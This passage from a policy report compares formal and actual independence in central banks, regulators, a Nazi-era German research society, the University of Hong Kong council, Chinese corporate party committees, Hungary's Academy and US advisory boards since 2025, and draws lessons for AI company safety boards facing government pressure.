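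The main weakness of the data is that Binder could only count pressure that somebody noticed and wrote down. A bank that complies with its government before being threatened would not be counted. In a blog post with the same title, Binder quotes the economist James Forder, who described central banks that are independent by statute even though everyone involved accepts that the government will get its way. The 10% is therefore better read as a rate of open conflict than of political influence. Binder (2024) notes that politicians have been interfering with central banks without changing their legal independence, and that researchers have far better data on the law than on the interference.

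*Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* uses machine learning to classify more than 9,000 analyst reports. It starts from a bargaining model in which populist politicians can often make a nominally independent central bank comply without changing its legal status. In the data, populists were more likely than other politicians to put public pressure on the central bank, unless financial markets constrained them. They were also more likely to get concessions on interest rates. This is among the most direct statistical evidence for conversion without formal change, but a rate cut that follows public pressure isn't always a concession. The economy may have needed the cut anyway, and analysts who know about the pressure may be quick to link the two.

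Central Banking's *Some central banks report pressure to change monetary policy* reports that around 15% of the central banks that answered its 2025 survey had faced pressure to change policy or had other concerns about their independence. We shouldn't read this as a rise from Binder's 10%, because the 2025 survey covers only banks that chose to answer and counts other concerns as well as cases of pressure.

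### What else regulators need

Central banks have more prestige than most public bodies, and markets watch them more closely. Regulators of telecoms, energy or medicines are more typical, and studies of them examine which conditions other than the law are associated with independence in practice.

*De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) compared a small set of European regulators and found that legal protection was neither enough to produce independence in practice nor required for it. The paper used fuzzy-set analysis, which scores each regulator from 0 to 1 on how fully it belongs to a category, such as "independent on paper" or "independent in practice". A regulator that scored higher on paper than in practice, say 0.9 and 0.4, would be a counterexample to the claim that legal protection is enough. One that scored higher in practice than on paper, say 0.8 and 0.3, would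 be a counterexample to the claim that legal protection is required.

Maggetti found that three other conditions mattered more: the regulator's age, its membership of European networks of regulators, and the number of veto players in its country, meaning the parties and institutions that must agree before policy can change. Each has a plausible explanation. An older agency has had time to build expertise and a reputation. An agency in a network can call on foreign colleagues who face the same questions. A government that needs the consent of several parties or chambers finds it harder to overrule a regulator or rewrite its powers, as in the model by Calvert and colleagues. A review of Maggetti's later book describes a similar result, in which an agency's stage of life and its networks explained its independence better than its legal position did.

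The main weakness is the small sample, since rescoring one or two regulators could change which combinations of conditions seem to matter. The direction of causation is also unclear, because governments may leave alone the agencies that never trouble them, allowing those agencies to last longer.

Hanretty and Koop also studied Western European regulators, but they used statistical analysis and reached a more favourable view of the law. They used the appointments of chief executives as a proxy for actual independence and found that formal independence was an important determinant of it. The strength of the rule of law and the number of veto players also mattered.

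These results are compatible because Maggetti's method tests for exceptions to a rule, while Hanretty and Koop's estimates an average effect. A strong statute can raise the chance that a regulator acts independently even though some well-protected regulators obey the government and some poorly protected ones don't. Similarly, smoking greatly raises the risk of lung cancer, although it is neither necessary nor sufficient to cause it.

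The weak point in Hanretty and Koop's study is its use of appointments as a proxy for independence in practice. Appointments can show whether politics decides who gets the job, but they don't show how that person then acts, and an agency head with no party background may still defer to the minister on every difficult case. Gilardi and Maggetti treat an agency's ability to judge its own interests and values as one of two components of independence, and that ability is hard to see in a list of appointments.

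Legal protection may also change what politicians do. Rangoni and Thatcher (2022), in *National de-delegation in multi-level settings*, describe how national politicians in Europe gave independent regulators significant power over markets such as communications and energy, and then politicised those regulators. A statute that described an agency accurately when it passed can therefore become less accurate over time.

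### The effect of pressure over time

In any comparison between countries, some other difference could explain the result. Another approach is to follow one institution as the pressure on it rises and falls.

Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, went through the daily schedules of US presidents from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings, calls and other contacts with Federal Reserve officials. The average contact lasted 53 minutes, and 92% were with the chair. Nixon had 160 contacts with Fed officials in under six years, while Clinton had six in eight years. The Fed was legally independent of the White House under both presidents, as it had been since a 1951 agreement with the Treasury.

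However, a president may contact the Fed chair without applying pressure. A recession, for example, may lead the president to call and the Fed to cut rates. To separate pressure from such cases, Drechsel built a model of six quarterly series: contacts, a short-term interest rate, the price level, output, government spending and the deficit. The model predicts each series from the previous eight quarters of all six. Anything it fails to predict must come from a new disturbance, and it is difficult to decide which disturbances were political.

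Drechsel assumes that a burst of political pressure raises the number of contacts, lowers interest rates and raises prices, at least at first. He also assumes that political pressure explains more of the spike in contacts in late 1971 than all other causes combined. Nixon and Burns had 17 contacts in each of the last two quarters of that year, and the tapes and Burns's diary make the purpose of many of them fairly clear.

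In the resulting estimates, ten extra contacts in a quarter lower the interest rate by about one percentage point and leave prices about 4% higher after several years. Scaling the price effect to 17 contacts, half of Nixon's 34 over six months, gives Drechsel's headline figure of about 7%. An earlier version of the study, *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, gave a figure of more than 8%. Output doesn't seem to rise, so a president who pressures the Fed to create growth may get only inflation. Pressure that newspapers reported had about twice the effect on prices for the same cut in rates, probably because people who heard about it expected more inflation.

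The estimates are highly uncertain. The model's 68% probability range lies above zero at several points, but 68% is a lenient standard. The price effect is also weaker when the years before 1951 are left out. This would fit the idea that formal independence gave the Fed some protection, but the Second World War and its price controls make those years hard to interpret. The suspension of the dollar's link to gold in August 1971 could also confound the results. To test for this, Drechsel estimated a general inflationary shock in 1971 without the contact data, and that shock raised prices only briefly. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s as a second known episode gave results similar to those from Nixon alone.

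The most important limitation for this report is that Drechsel assumes Burns gave in. The model estimates what happens to the economy after a central bank yields, not how likely it is to yield. Drechsel gives separate evidence on that point from the votes of the Fed's rate-setting committee. Between Burns's appointment and the 1972 election, members cast 22 dissenting votes, 20 of them for tighter policy than the committee chose. From the election until Nixon resigned, they cast 17, of which 12 were for easier policy. Burns therefore seems to have been on the loose side of his committee before the election and on the tight side after it. This pattern suggests he yielded to pressure, but inflation was also much higher after the election, which would have given any chairman a reason to tighten. The economist Robert Hetzel explains the earlier period differently, arguing that Burns sincerely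 blamed inflation on causes such as union power rather than on monetary policy.

A president can also apply pressure in public. During his first term, Donald Trump repeatedly used Twitter to demand lower interest rates. *Threats to central bank independence* (Bianchi, Kind and Kung, 2020) compares the prices of futures contracts just before and just after each of these tweets. These prices reflect the interest rate that traders expect the Fed to set in a given month. Because the window around each tweet is short, other economic news is unlikely to have caused the price changes within it.

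On average, the tweets lowered the expected rate by a cumulative total of about 0.10 percentage points, and by up to 0.185 points for the most distant months. The Fed usually changes its rate in steps of 0.25 points, so traders behaved as if the tweets had made one ordinary cut noticeably more likely. The published version, *Threats to Central Bank Independence* (2023), reports that the tweets also raised share prices and lowered long-term government bond yields, and that a separate statistical model suggests they had an important effect on the Fed's actual policy.

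The timing makes this a cleaner design than counting contacts over a quarter, but it measures traders' beliefs about the Fed, and traders may have overestimated how much its officials cared about the president's opinion. The stronger claim about actual policy depends on the separate model, which lacks the advantage of the short window. Bianchi and colleagues also studied only one president, and their data predate the much harsher dispute of 2025 and 2026. Still, professional investors with money at stake thought the president's wishes mattered despite the Fed's legal protection.

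### The missing experiment

All these studies are observational. There doesn't appear to be any controlled experiment on a real board under government pressure. Such an experiment would require officials to threaten a randomly chosen group of boards, so that a researcher could compare their decisions with those of boards left alone. No government would agree to this, and an ethics committee should reject it.

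In a more modest study, researchers could give experienced directors the same safety file, tell half that a minister wants the model released and half that the minister wants it held back, and compare their votes. This would be close to the test of actual independence set out earlier. But volunteers would lose nothing by refusing an imaginary minister, so researchers would learn more about deference than about fear.

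### From public bodies to private boards

Written protection is only a moderate guide to how a body behaves, and this general finding probably applies to a safety board inside an AI company too, though the details apply less well. The finding holds for central banks and several kinds of regulator, and it doesn't depend on the body being public.

In the industrial countries, limits on lending to the government accounted for the whole relationship between law and inflation, and rules about the governor's appointment and dismissal made no significant contribution. One possible reason is that outsiders can more easily check whether a bank has exceeded a lending limit than whether a governor resigned freely. A company that wanted its charter to hold under pressure might therefore do better with a rule like "no release until the committee has published its finding" than with a detailed procedure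 for choosing committee members. But this is a guess from one study of a different kind of body, and lending limits may have worked because lending to governments causes inflation.

A government usually needs a legislature to rewrite a central bank's statute, which is why veto players protect regulators. It can't rewrite a company's charter at all, so in that respect a private board is safer. However, the directors and shareholders who can rewrite the charter may want a dispute with the government to end. An administration can also cancel contracts or open an investigation without asking the legislature, so a divided Congress may protect an AI developer less than it protects an agency. The rule of law, which was important in Hanretty and Koop's results, should matter for private boards as well as agencies, since a charter gives little protection if courts won't enforce it.

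The AI boards look weak on Maggetti's other conditions. Anthropic's Trust dates from 2023 and OpenAI's safety committee from 2024, so neither has had long to build a reputation that would make officials hesitate to pressure it. They also don't seem to have anything like the networks through which European regulators support one another.

Measuring a safety board's independence is a bigger problem. Turnover is informative when a country changes its central bank governor ten times in ten years. But a safety board with a handful of members and two or three years of history might lose two of them to illness or a better job, and its turnover rate would look alarming. Outsiders would need to know why each person left. Safety boards also have no equivalent of the inflation rate, which is measured every month and lets economists see the results of bad monetary policy within a few years. A board that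 approves unsafe models may have a clean record until one of them causes serious harm.

Drechsel's and Bianchi's numbers also can't be converted into a rate at which safety boards give in. A 7% rise in prices reflects the behaviour of millions of people who set wages and prices, and no similar process follows the release of a model. However, researchers could apply the method used by Bianchi and colleagues to a developer whose shares trade publicly, by looking at how the share price moves in the minutes after an official attacks the company. A fall would show that investors expect the dispute to be expensive, but not whether they expect the company to resist or give in.

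Financial markets sometimes restrain a populist president who attacks a central bank, because bond investors may demand higher interest from his government, giving it a reason to stop. If he attacks a private AI developer, markets may instead add to the pressure on the company, since much of the loss falls on its own shareholders.

Nearly all of this research concerns pressure to loosen policy. Binder found that governments almost always want looser policy from their central banks, and Drechsel defines pressure as a push for lower interest rates. This resembles a government pushing to release an AI model or remove its safety limits. The statistics provide very little evidence about governments that demand more caution than a board thinks necessary.

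## Case histories: a German research society, a Hong Kong university and Chinese companies

To learn how a particular board gave in, we need letters, budgets and vote counts from single bodies, because averages across many countries don't show this. Between 1933 and 1937 the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, then Germany's leading research organisation, dismissed most of its Jewish staff and moved closer to the army while its statutes stayed the same. In 2015 the council of the University of Hong Kong used its ordinary powers to turn down a law professor with ties to the democracy movement. Many Chinese companies, by contrast, changed their charters to give the Communist Party a role, and some had no obligation to.

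These three cases were selected, so they can show how a mechanism works but not how common it is. Only the research on Chinese companies includes both companies that complied and companies that resisted, and it counts charter amendments rather than board decisions.

### The Kaiser Wilhelm Society under its old statutes

The Kaiser Wilhelm Society was founded in 1911. It ran its own research institutes, and industry and the state shared the cost, according to *History of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society*, published by its successor, the Max Planck Society. Legally it was a private association with an elected president and a governing senate. Ash (2015) notes in *Ressourcenaustausche* that from 1920 the Prussian and national governments could name half of the senators.

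In the 1920s this closeness helped the society. Hachtmann (2010), in *Im Spannungsfeld zwischen Staat und Wissenschaft*, describes how its managers brought leading politicians and industrialists into the senate or made them supporting members. When the society asked for a grant or a new institute, the officials it dealt with were usually members already, so in Hachtmann's phrase the society was negotiating with itself. By 1933 public funds supplied about two-thirds of its income. The Nazi government therefore gained control of half the senate appointments and most of the budget without having to change any rules.

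In April 1933 the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service gave the Nazi regime a basis for expelling people of Jewish descent from government agencies, and the Kaiser Wilhelm Society applied it to its own staff. The society's president, the physicist Max Planck, met with Hitler but achieved nothing. The society then dismissed 126 people, 104 of them scientists, according to the Max Planck Society's *Jewish scientists are dismissed from the Kaiser Wilhelm Institutes*.

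Few people resisted. The chemist Otto Hahn proposed a protest by professors, but Planck talked him out of it. By Hahn's later account, Planck said that if thirty professors protested, many more would side with Hitler the next day because they wanted the vacant posts. He may have been right, since *How research and funding were “Aryanised”*, a history page of the German Research Foundation (DFG), describes many junior researchers who saw the dismissals as a chance to advance their own careers. Loyalty among colleagues can help a board resist pressure, as in the five-member example, but Planck expected somebody more willing to replace each person who refused.

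Fritz Haber, who directed the institute for physical chemistry, could have kept his post because he was a war veteran, but he resigned rather than dismiss his Jewish staff. His successor was chosen on political grounds. Others tried to rely on the law's exemptions, which didn't last. The biochemist Carl Neuberg had served at the front and escaped dismissal in 1933, but had to go on leave in 1934, according to the Max Planck Institute of Biochemistry's *The Present of the Past*.

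The dismissals are only partly an example of conversion without formal change. The society's statutes stayed the same, but the country's law had changed, and the society's leaders could tell themselves that they were obeying it. Military research is a clearer example, because the leaders did not need to be ordered to do it.

In May 1933 Planck told the society's general meeting that no German capable of work could stand aside, and that Hitler himself had proclaimed the task of joining forces to rebuild the country. Hachtmann (2004), in *Eine Erfolgsgeschichte*, quotes the speech as evidence that the society's leaders shared the enthusiasm of that spring. That autumn the society planned to close its institute for fibre chemistry. On 7 December Theodor Vahlen, the official responsible for science at the Prussian education ministry, wrote to Planck that the society had abandoned its military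 duties "under the influence of pacifist tendencies".

Planck rejected the charge of pacifism "most emphatically" rather than argue that an independent society chooses its own research. He wrote that the society had kept in constant touch with the defence ministry about military questions, "in the most discreet manner", even while the Treaty of Versailles restricted German science. Hachtmann confirms this in *Die Kaiser-Wilhelm-Gesellschaft 1933 bis 1945*. From the mid-1920s nearly all of the society's relevant institutes did arms research that the treaty forbade, and officers in civilian clothes delivered the money in person.

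The society closed the institute even though an official had attacked the decision as harmful to the nation, and the ministry never repeated the accusation. The society won in this narrow sense, but it defended itself by proving its loyalty. One of its most influential senators, the steel industrialist Albert Vögler, went further in late 1933, calling for the revival of a wartime foundation for military science and the creation of a scientific "general staff". The government largely carried out his plan in 1937, when it founded the Reich Research Council.

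The society would almost certainly not have dismissed the scientists if the government had wanted them to stay. It had employed them for years and gave in only when a new regime demanded their dismissal. It is harder to judge whether the society would have avoided arms research if the government had opposed it. Its leaders had grown up under the Kaiser, admired the army, and supported secret rearmament under a democratic government. They would probably have welcomed open rearmament under any nationalist government, so the new regime hardly needed to persuade them.

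### New statutes and a growing budget

In 1937 the senate adopted statutes that the ministry had drafted. These introduced the leader principle, under which a single leader holds authority instead of a voting body, and gave the minister extensive powers to intervene, according to the Max Planck Society's *The KWS introduces the ‘Führerprinzip’*. Planck did not stand for re-election, partly because of his age. The senate elected Carl Bosch, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who chaired the board of the chemicals company IG Farben. Friedrich Glum, who had run the society's administration since 1920, retired at 46, and Ernst Telschow, whom the Nazi Party trusted, replaced him.

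The change of managers was perhaps as important as the change of statutes. Glum had praised Mussolini in print and welcomed Hitler's takeover, but he also lectured the Nazis in newspaper articles about their shortcomings. The clubs where he had met powerful people lost their influence in 1933. Telschow quietly joined the party in May of that year, kept his political opinions to himself and made friends with the officials who controlled research money. In Hachtmann's account, such personal ties became more valuable because the regime relied less on regular official channels. In July 1936, a year before he took over from Glum, Telschow also became research coordinator in the government's raw materials and foreign exchange staff, which was part of its preparations for war.

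Hachtmann compares the society's income with that of the Prussian Academy of Sciences, which worked mainly in the humanities. He cautions that the public share is only a rough guide from 1936 on, because party organisations had taken over some functions of the state.

| Year | Society's income (million Reichsmarks) | Share from public funds | Academy's income (million Reichsmarks) |
|---|---|---|---|
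| 1933 | 5.3 | 65.5% | 0.44 |
| 1936 | 5.7 | 84.5% | 0.54 |
| 1937 | 7.5 | 88.4% | 0.50 |
| 1938 | 9.6 | 70.9% | 0.55 |
| 1943 | 14.7 | 63.7% | 0.56 |

The public share of the society's budget peaked at nearly nine-tenths in the year the senate accepted the ministry's statutes, so the senate could not easily refuse them. However, we can't attribute the later growth to the new statutes, because Germany sped up its rearmament greatly under the Four-Year Plan of September 1936. The society's scientific and technical institutes grew with rearmament, while the combined budgets of its humanities and law institutes barely changed.

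The official budget also leaves out some of the inducements. In November 1938 an SS officer named Zimmermann, who sat on the supervisory board of the society's metals institute, offered the institute money from fines that companies had paid for breaking customs and currency rules. The board accepted gladly, on condition that the money never appear in the regular budget. Hachtmann's spot checks suggest that the real budgets of institutes important to the war were up to 30% above the official ones.

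Even then the regime interfered little with scientific appointments. Hachtmann finds only three directors between 1933 and 1945 whose selection was mainly political: Haber's two successors and Werner Hoppenstedt, an early Nazi who headed an institute in Rome that produced cultural propaganda. The regime wanted good scientists working on weapons and substitutes for imported materials, and the society was already good at choosing them. It even let the society keep the Kaiser's name, despite disliking monarchists.

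### Did the society keep any autonomy?

After the war the society's former leaders described the Nazi years as a struggle to survive. In 1954 Hahn said that the society had preserved its independence only with difficulty. The biochemist Adolf Butenandt recalled in 1985 that Planck had compared Nazi rule to a thunderstorm, in which a few trees fall and shouting is pointless. Some historians accepted much of this account. Kristie Macrakis called her 1993 book *Surviving the Swastika*, and Ulrike Kohl argued in 2002 that the society's presidents had accommodated the regime to protect what independence remained.

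Hachtmann disagrees with both. He writes that the society did better under the Nazis than ever before in money, new institutes and prestige, at least until heavy bombing began in 1942 and 1943. The autonomy it kept was nominal. It remained a separate organisation, but that doesn't show how closely it worked with the regime. He thinks the story of survival emerged after 1945 because it excused the people who told it.

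Ash sees the relationship between scientists and the state as an exchange, in which scientists supplied expertise and prestige while the state supplied money and staff. He rejects the idea that politics corrupted a previously pure science. Hachtmann finds even the idea of an exchange too neutral, because it leaves out how far the society's leaders agreed with the regime's aims.

Part of the dispute is about what a society has to control before we call it autonomous. The society kept much of its control over which researchers it chose, with the terrible exception that it could no longer employ Jews, but it had little control over what the research was for, or rarely tried to use it. Where the records allow a check, Hachtmann's case is stronger, since he relies on budgets and letters from the period, while the survival story relies largely on memories from after 1945. His evidence on motive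 is weaker, because a president who privately hated the regime could have written Planck's letter of December 1933, and so could one who admired it.

The society could point to real scientific freedom throughout, which is the worrying part for a safety board. An AI developer's committee might likewise choose its own evaluators and publish excellent technical work, yet never oppose the government on whether to release a model.

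### The University of Hong Kong's council

Hong Kong's chief executive, the head of its government, is by law also the university's chancellor. In 2015, as chancellor, he could appoint seven members of the university's council, including its chairman. The other members were the university's president and treasurer, elected staff and students, and outsiders chosen by the council or another university body. The council made the final decision on senior appointments and did not have to follow its search committees' recommendations.

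One such committee unanimously recommended Johannes Chan, a human rights lawyer and former dean of law, for pro-vice-chancellor in charge of academic staffing and resources. He was the only candidate. The post had been vacant for about five years (Hong Kong Free Press, 2015). Chan had close ties to his colleague Benny Tai, who had co-founded Occupy Central, the civil disobedience campaign behind the 2014 democracy protests. The university had also investigated Chan over a donation related to the protests.

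The council delayed its decision for months. In July 2015 students who objected to the delay stormed a meeting, which ended in chaos, according to Times Higher Education's *Hong Kong students 'storm meeting' after council fails to appoint liberal* (2015). On 29 September the council rejected Chan by 12 votes to 8 in a secret ballot. Times Higher Education reported that before the vote the university's president, Peter Mathieson, said he thought there had been "orchestrated" pressure on him and others.

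The government's appointees could not have defeated Chan alone. The chairman, Edward Leong Che-hung, did not vote, so even if the chief executive's other six appointees all opposed Chan, at least six other members did too. A press report, *HKU council votes against promotion for Johannes Chan* (2015), named eight members who had allegedly spoken against him, including Lo Chung-mau, a professor of surgery at the university. Appointments may have influenced the result indirectly, since the chief executive's appointees helped pick some of the other members. But some members may have thought Chan was the wrong person, or that promoting him would bring the university years of political trouble.

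That last motive can make prudence hard to distinguish from compliance. A member who sincerely wants to protect the university from an angry government might vote exactly as the government hoped. Under the test of actual independence, this still counts as giving in, because the vote would change if the government's wishes changed.

Leong said that the decision served the "long-term best interests" of the university but declined to explain it, citing confidentiality, according to the South China Morning Post. The student member, Billy Fung, broke that confidentiality. He said that some members had questioned Chan's academic credentials and that one had said Chan became dean only because he was a nice person. The law faculty published a long rebuttal, described in *HKU law school rallies to defend Johannes Chan* (2015). Chan was Hong Kong's only honorary senior counsel, a distinction he received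 in 2003 for service to the law.

The council can reasonably be defended. A governing body needs the power to reject recommendations, and academics can be wrong about who would manage a university's staffing well. Members also owe candidates some privacy, and may need it to speak candidly. *To move forward, University of Hong Kong's ruling council must explain*, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, argued that the nomination had become so political that either result would have caused an outcry. It argued that the university had to accept the decision, but that the council should explain it.

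The defence would be more convincing if the council had given its reasons before anyone leaked them. The leaked reasons also don't fit the case very well, because the search committee had considered Chan's qualifications and recommended him unanimously. It would help to know how often the council had rejected a committee's only candidate before. The vote looks ordinary if it did so regularly, but politics becomes the more likely explanation if it had almost never done so. Even that record wouldn't settle the question, because nobody outside the council knows how each member voted or why.

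In theory, a secret ballot should protect board members from officials who want to reward or punish individual votes. In Hong Kong, it also protected any member who had followed the government's wishes from having to defend that choice to colleagues and students. A safety board could avoid part of this problem by keeping individual votes secret but publishing the reasons for its decision.

Nobody changed the council's rules to get this result. Zhao, Ng and colleagues reported that Chan asked for a public explanation and said he would not go to court. Staff planned a silent march in defence of the university's autonomy. At a meeting that autumn, alumni voted overwhelmingly against appointing Arthur Li, a council member loyal to Beijing, as the next chairman, according to the South China Morning Post's *'Anyone but Arthur Li Kwok-cheung'*. The votes were only advisory, and the chief executive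 appointed Li at the end of the year. The power to appoint a chairman had always belonged to the university's chancellor, a post the chief executive holds.

### Party committees in Chinese companies

In 2015 the Chinese Communist Party began a "party-building" policy, telling state-owned companies to write the Party into their charters. Party and state bodies circulated a template with ten provisions. *Party Building or Noisy Signaling*, a summary published by the European Corporate Governance Institute, explains that some were purely symbolic, such as a mention of the Party's constitution. Others gave the company's internal Party committee a part in major business decisions.

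The government instructed state-owned companies as their owner. The policy was mandatory for them, and the government could use its shares to enforce it. Yet Lin and Milhaupt (2021), in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling*, found that about 10% of listed state-owned companies failed to follow it between 2015 and 2018. Nearly 6% of listed private companies adopted some of its provisions, although it was not directed at them at the time.

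Ownership helps to explain which state companies complied. Those that amended their charters tended to have more shares held directly by the state, smaller outside shareholders and fewer layers of ownership between them and the government, according to SCCEI's *CCP Influence over China’s Corporate Governance*, a Stanford research brief. State companies with large non-state shareholders, or with shares listed outside mainland China, were less likely to adopt the more intrusive provisions, a later ECGI article reports. One possible reason is that Chinese law requires a two-thirds shareholder vote to amend a company's charter, so a large outside shareholder may be able to block a change or bargain over it.

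Investors therefore don't always add to a government's pressure on a company. They may resist when officials ask for a permanent share in decisions, which is harder for them to accept than losing a single dispute. The evidence is a correlation, though, and a government may also have left its internationally listed companies alone because it wanted foreign capital.

Private companies had more freedom, so their choices are better evidence about anticipatory compliance. Most early adopters had politically connected directors or chief executives. By the end of 2022, after the Party had extended its call to private companies, nearly 37% of listed private companies had amended their charters to set up Party committees, but fewer than 5% had adopted the more intrusive governance terms.

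The much smaller figure suggests that most of the 37% of China's listed private companies that changed their charters were signalling loyalty to the Party, not giving it control. A company can add a respectful paragraph to its charter and carry on as before, so the change of rules may exaggerate the change in conduct. In Germany before 1937, by contrast, an observer who read only the society's statutes would have missed the change in conduct completely.

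A symbolic clause could still become important later, because it gives a Party committee a recognised place in the company. Managers may start to consult the committee because refusing would now look hostile. The studies don't show how often this happens, since they count charter provisions and don't observe board meetings. Milhaupt and Lin argued in a letter to the US securities regulator that Chinese companies listed in America should disclose every charter provision that refers to the Party or its committee. Investors would then know which companies have such provisions, but would still have to guess how the companies use them.

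The state can also gain influence over private companies by buying a small stake, often about 1%, that comes with the right to name a director. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of the main Chinese operating company of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and has since become one of China's leading AI developers. The fund gained one of three board seats. One director can't outvote two others, and the shares carry almost no weight in an ordinary vote, but a director hears about plans early and can tell colleagues what officials would think of them. In Calvert and colleagues' terms, the seat makes it easier for the other directors to work out what the government will tolerate, so officials may seldom have to correct the company afterwards.

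For AI developers, this is evidence of access, but it doesn't establish that a state-named director has changed a decision about a model. The charter figures are indirect evidence too, and they cover only listed companies up to December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. Regulators can also tell a Chinese developer what the government wants, so it may not need a Party committee for that. If such a company held back a model, its charter wouldn't show how much of the decision was due to regulation, the committee, the state's director or the managers' own judgement.

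### When the government does change the rules

On 2 July 2019, Hungary's parliament passed a law that moved the Hungarian Academy of Sciences' 15 research institutes to a new body, the Eötvös Loránd Research Network, and let that body use the Academy's property without paying for it. According to *Parliament votes to give Hungarian government control over Academy of Sciences* (2019), the government said this would modernise the research system, while researchers said it would limit academic freedom.

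The Academy and the government each chose six of the new board's 13 members, and they jointly nominated the president. But the prime minister formally appointed all 13, according to Index (2019), a Hungarian news site. DW reported that the president would have a casting vote. Viktor Orbán appointed Miklós Maróth, a former vice president of the Academy, as president for five years.

While the law was still a draft, the heads of the institutes had objected in the Hungarian Academy of Sciences' *Resolution by the leaders of the academy research network* that the board could reorganise the network by a simple majority and that the minister would choose the secretariat's financial manager. A simple majority of the 13 members is seven, so the government's six delegates needed only the president's support. A two-thirds rule would have required nine votes, including those of at least two of the Academy's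 own delegates.

The draft budget for 2020 also moved money from the Academy to the new network. The Academy had planned to spend 56.2 billion forints (about €175 million) in 2019. The draft gave it 16.9 billion and the network 48.5 billion, which together was about 16% more than the 2019 figure. However, the law guaranteed the institutes no basic funding, and scientists feared that they would have to compete for money project by project. Such funding can give a government influence over researchers even while it spends more on them.

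Hungary's government could take this route because it had a large majority in parliament and few other institutions could stop it. It still had to face protests in Budapest and put its plans in writing, so the institutes' leaders could read the draft and object to particular clauses before the vote. In Hong Kong, Chan's supporters had a vote count and one student's account of a private meeting. Most of the people with the strongest reason to object to the Kaiser Wilhelm Society's new statutes had been gone for four years when its senate voted on them in 1937.

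## Case histories: United States boards since 2025

The second Trump administration began dismissing members of public boards on the day it took office, 20 January 2025. By the end of June it had removed every member of a board that investigated cyberattacks and of the committee that recommends vaccines, and the president of the University of Virginia had resigned during a Justice Department investigation. Trump has had less success with the Federal Reserve. He has been trying since August 2025 to dismiss one of its governors, and in September 2026 the bank raised interest rates although he wanted lower ones.

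### The federal vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has recommended vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, since 1964. Its role is advisory, and the CDC's director can adopt, modify or reject its votes. But Congress has given its recommendations financial consequences, as the government's lawyers Woodward and Zorn (2026) explain in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*. Insurers and Medicaid must cover the vaccines the committee recommends, and a federal programme that buys vaccines for children uses its list.

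On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine advisory committee, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2026). tdefender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* reports that he cited their financial ties to drug companies. Two days later he announced the first replacements. Choosing members had previously taken about two years, with an open call for candidates, letters of recommendation and a review by a steering committee. Kennedy had been in office for less than four months, so his search was far shorter.

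The new committee soon voted differently from the old one. In 2025 it voted to remove thimerosal, a preservative, from flu vaccines and to downgrade its advice on COVID-19 vaccines, as Medical Economics (2026) reported. In December it weakened the recommendation for hepatitis B vaccination, according to the American College of Physicians' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026). It kept some existing advice, renewing the annual flu recommendations in June 2025.

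Kennedy's supporters see these changes as a correction. The lawyer Aaron Siri argues in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the old members promoted vaccines with little regard for safety, and that the replacements brought some balance. On this view, the government was asking for more caution, while critics thought it was removing protection against disease. Either way, Kennedy didn't have to persuade or frighten any sitting members, because he had replaced them all.

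The government had chosen the members of ACIP, the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, but still bypassed it for most of the changes made to the childhood vaccine schedule in January 2026. The CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, revised the schedule after a memorandum from the president, taking advice from the heads of three other health agencies. The revision cut the childhood recommendations by about a third, according to UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*, which summarises a report in The Guardian. Officials may have found even a friendly committee too slow, or thought they didn't need its consent.

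### A court stops the new committee

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and on 16 March 2026 a federal judge in Boston, Brian Murphy, ruled largely in their favour. A federal statute requires advisory committees to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view and in the functions they perform. Murphy interpreted this requirement using ACIP's charter, which calls for members with expertise in vaccines or immunisation. He found that at most six of the 15 current members had any meaningful experience with vaccines. Several of the others, including a psychiatrist and a transplant surgeon, were distinguished in unrelated fields.

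Murphy suspended 13 of the 15 appointments, the votes from three meetings and the January schedule. His ruling is preliminary, so it rests on what the medical groups will probably be able to prove.

Murphy used a recent version of the charter, signed by Kennedy. Its wording on the committee's purpose had hardly changed, so someone who read only the charter would have expected much the same kind of committee as before. In December 2025, after Kennedy had made most of his appointments, the government did drop one formal safeguard, a regulatory requirement that each federal advisory committee have a plan for balancing its membership.

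The government appealed only the suspension of the appointments. Woodward and Zorn argue that an appointment to an advisory committee harms nobody until the CDC's director adopts one of its recommendations, so a court has nothing to review. They also object that Murphy judged each member's credentials himself and suspended some members without finding them unqualified. The appeals judges seem to have had doubts too. At the hearing in October 2026, one said he couldn't tell what authority the order was based on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

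Murphy's order did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members. It left the committee without a quorum, and the committee has not met since December 2025. The Food and Drug Administration approved a new flu vaccine from Moderna in August 2026, but the committee could not meet to recommend it, so private insurers don't have to cover it (Money Talks News, *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*).

To explain the delay, Matthew Zorn told the appeals court that Kennedy wanted the committee back at work but expected another lawsuit over any new members. Siri replies that the government could have appointed a new committee at any time, and he suspects that the Justice Department wasn't trying to win. His claim that the department sought no faster relief is slightly overstated, because in June it asked the appeals court to speed up the case. At the end of October the CDC invited nominations for new members,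 and the next meeting is scheduled for February 2027, according to Jaxen, in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board brought together officials and private experts to investigate major cyberattacks. In January 2025 it was examining Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers linked to the Chinese state who had broken into nine US telecommunications companies. On 20 January the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed everyone on the department's advisory committees, including the board's members. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* gives his reasons as "eliminating the misuse of resources" and putting national security first.

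The members had no removal protection, so a single memo was enough to dismiss them. Huffman told them they were welcome to reapply. A former member said the Salt Typhoon review was "less than halfway" done, and an anonymous source called it "dead", according to Kowatek's *Trump admin fires security board investigating Chinese hack of large ISPs*. The board still had professional staff, but it doesn't appear to have published any findings on the attack.

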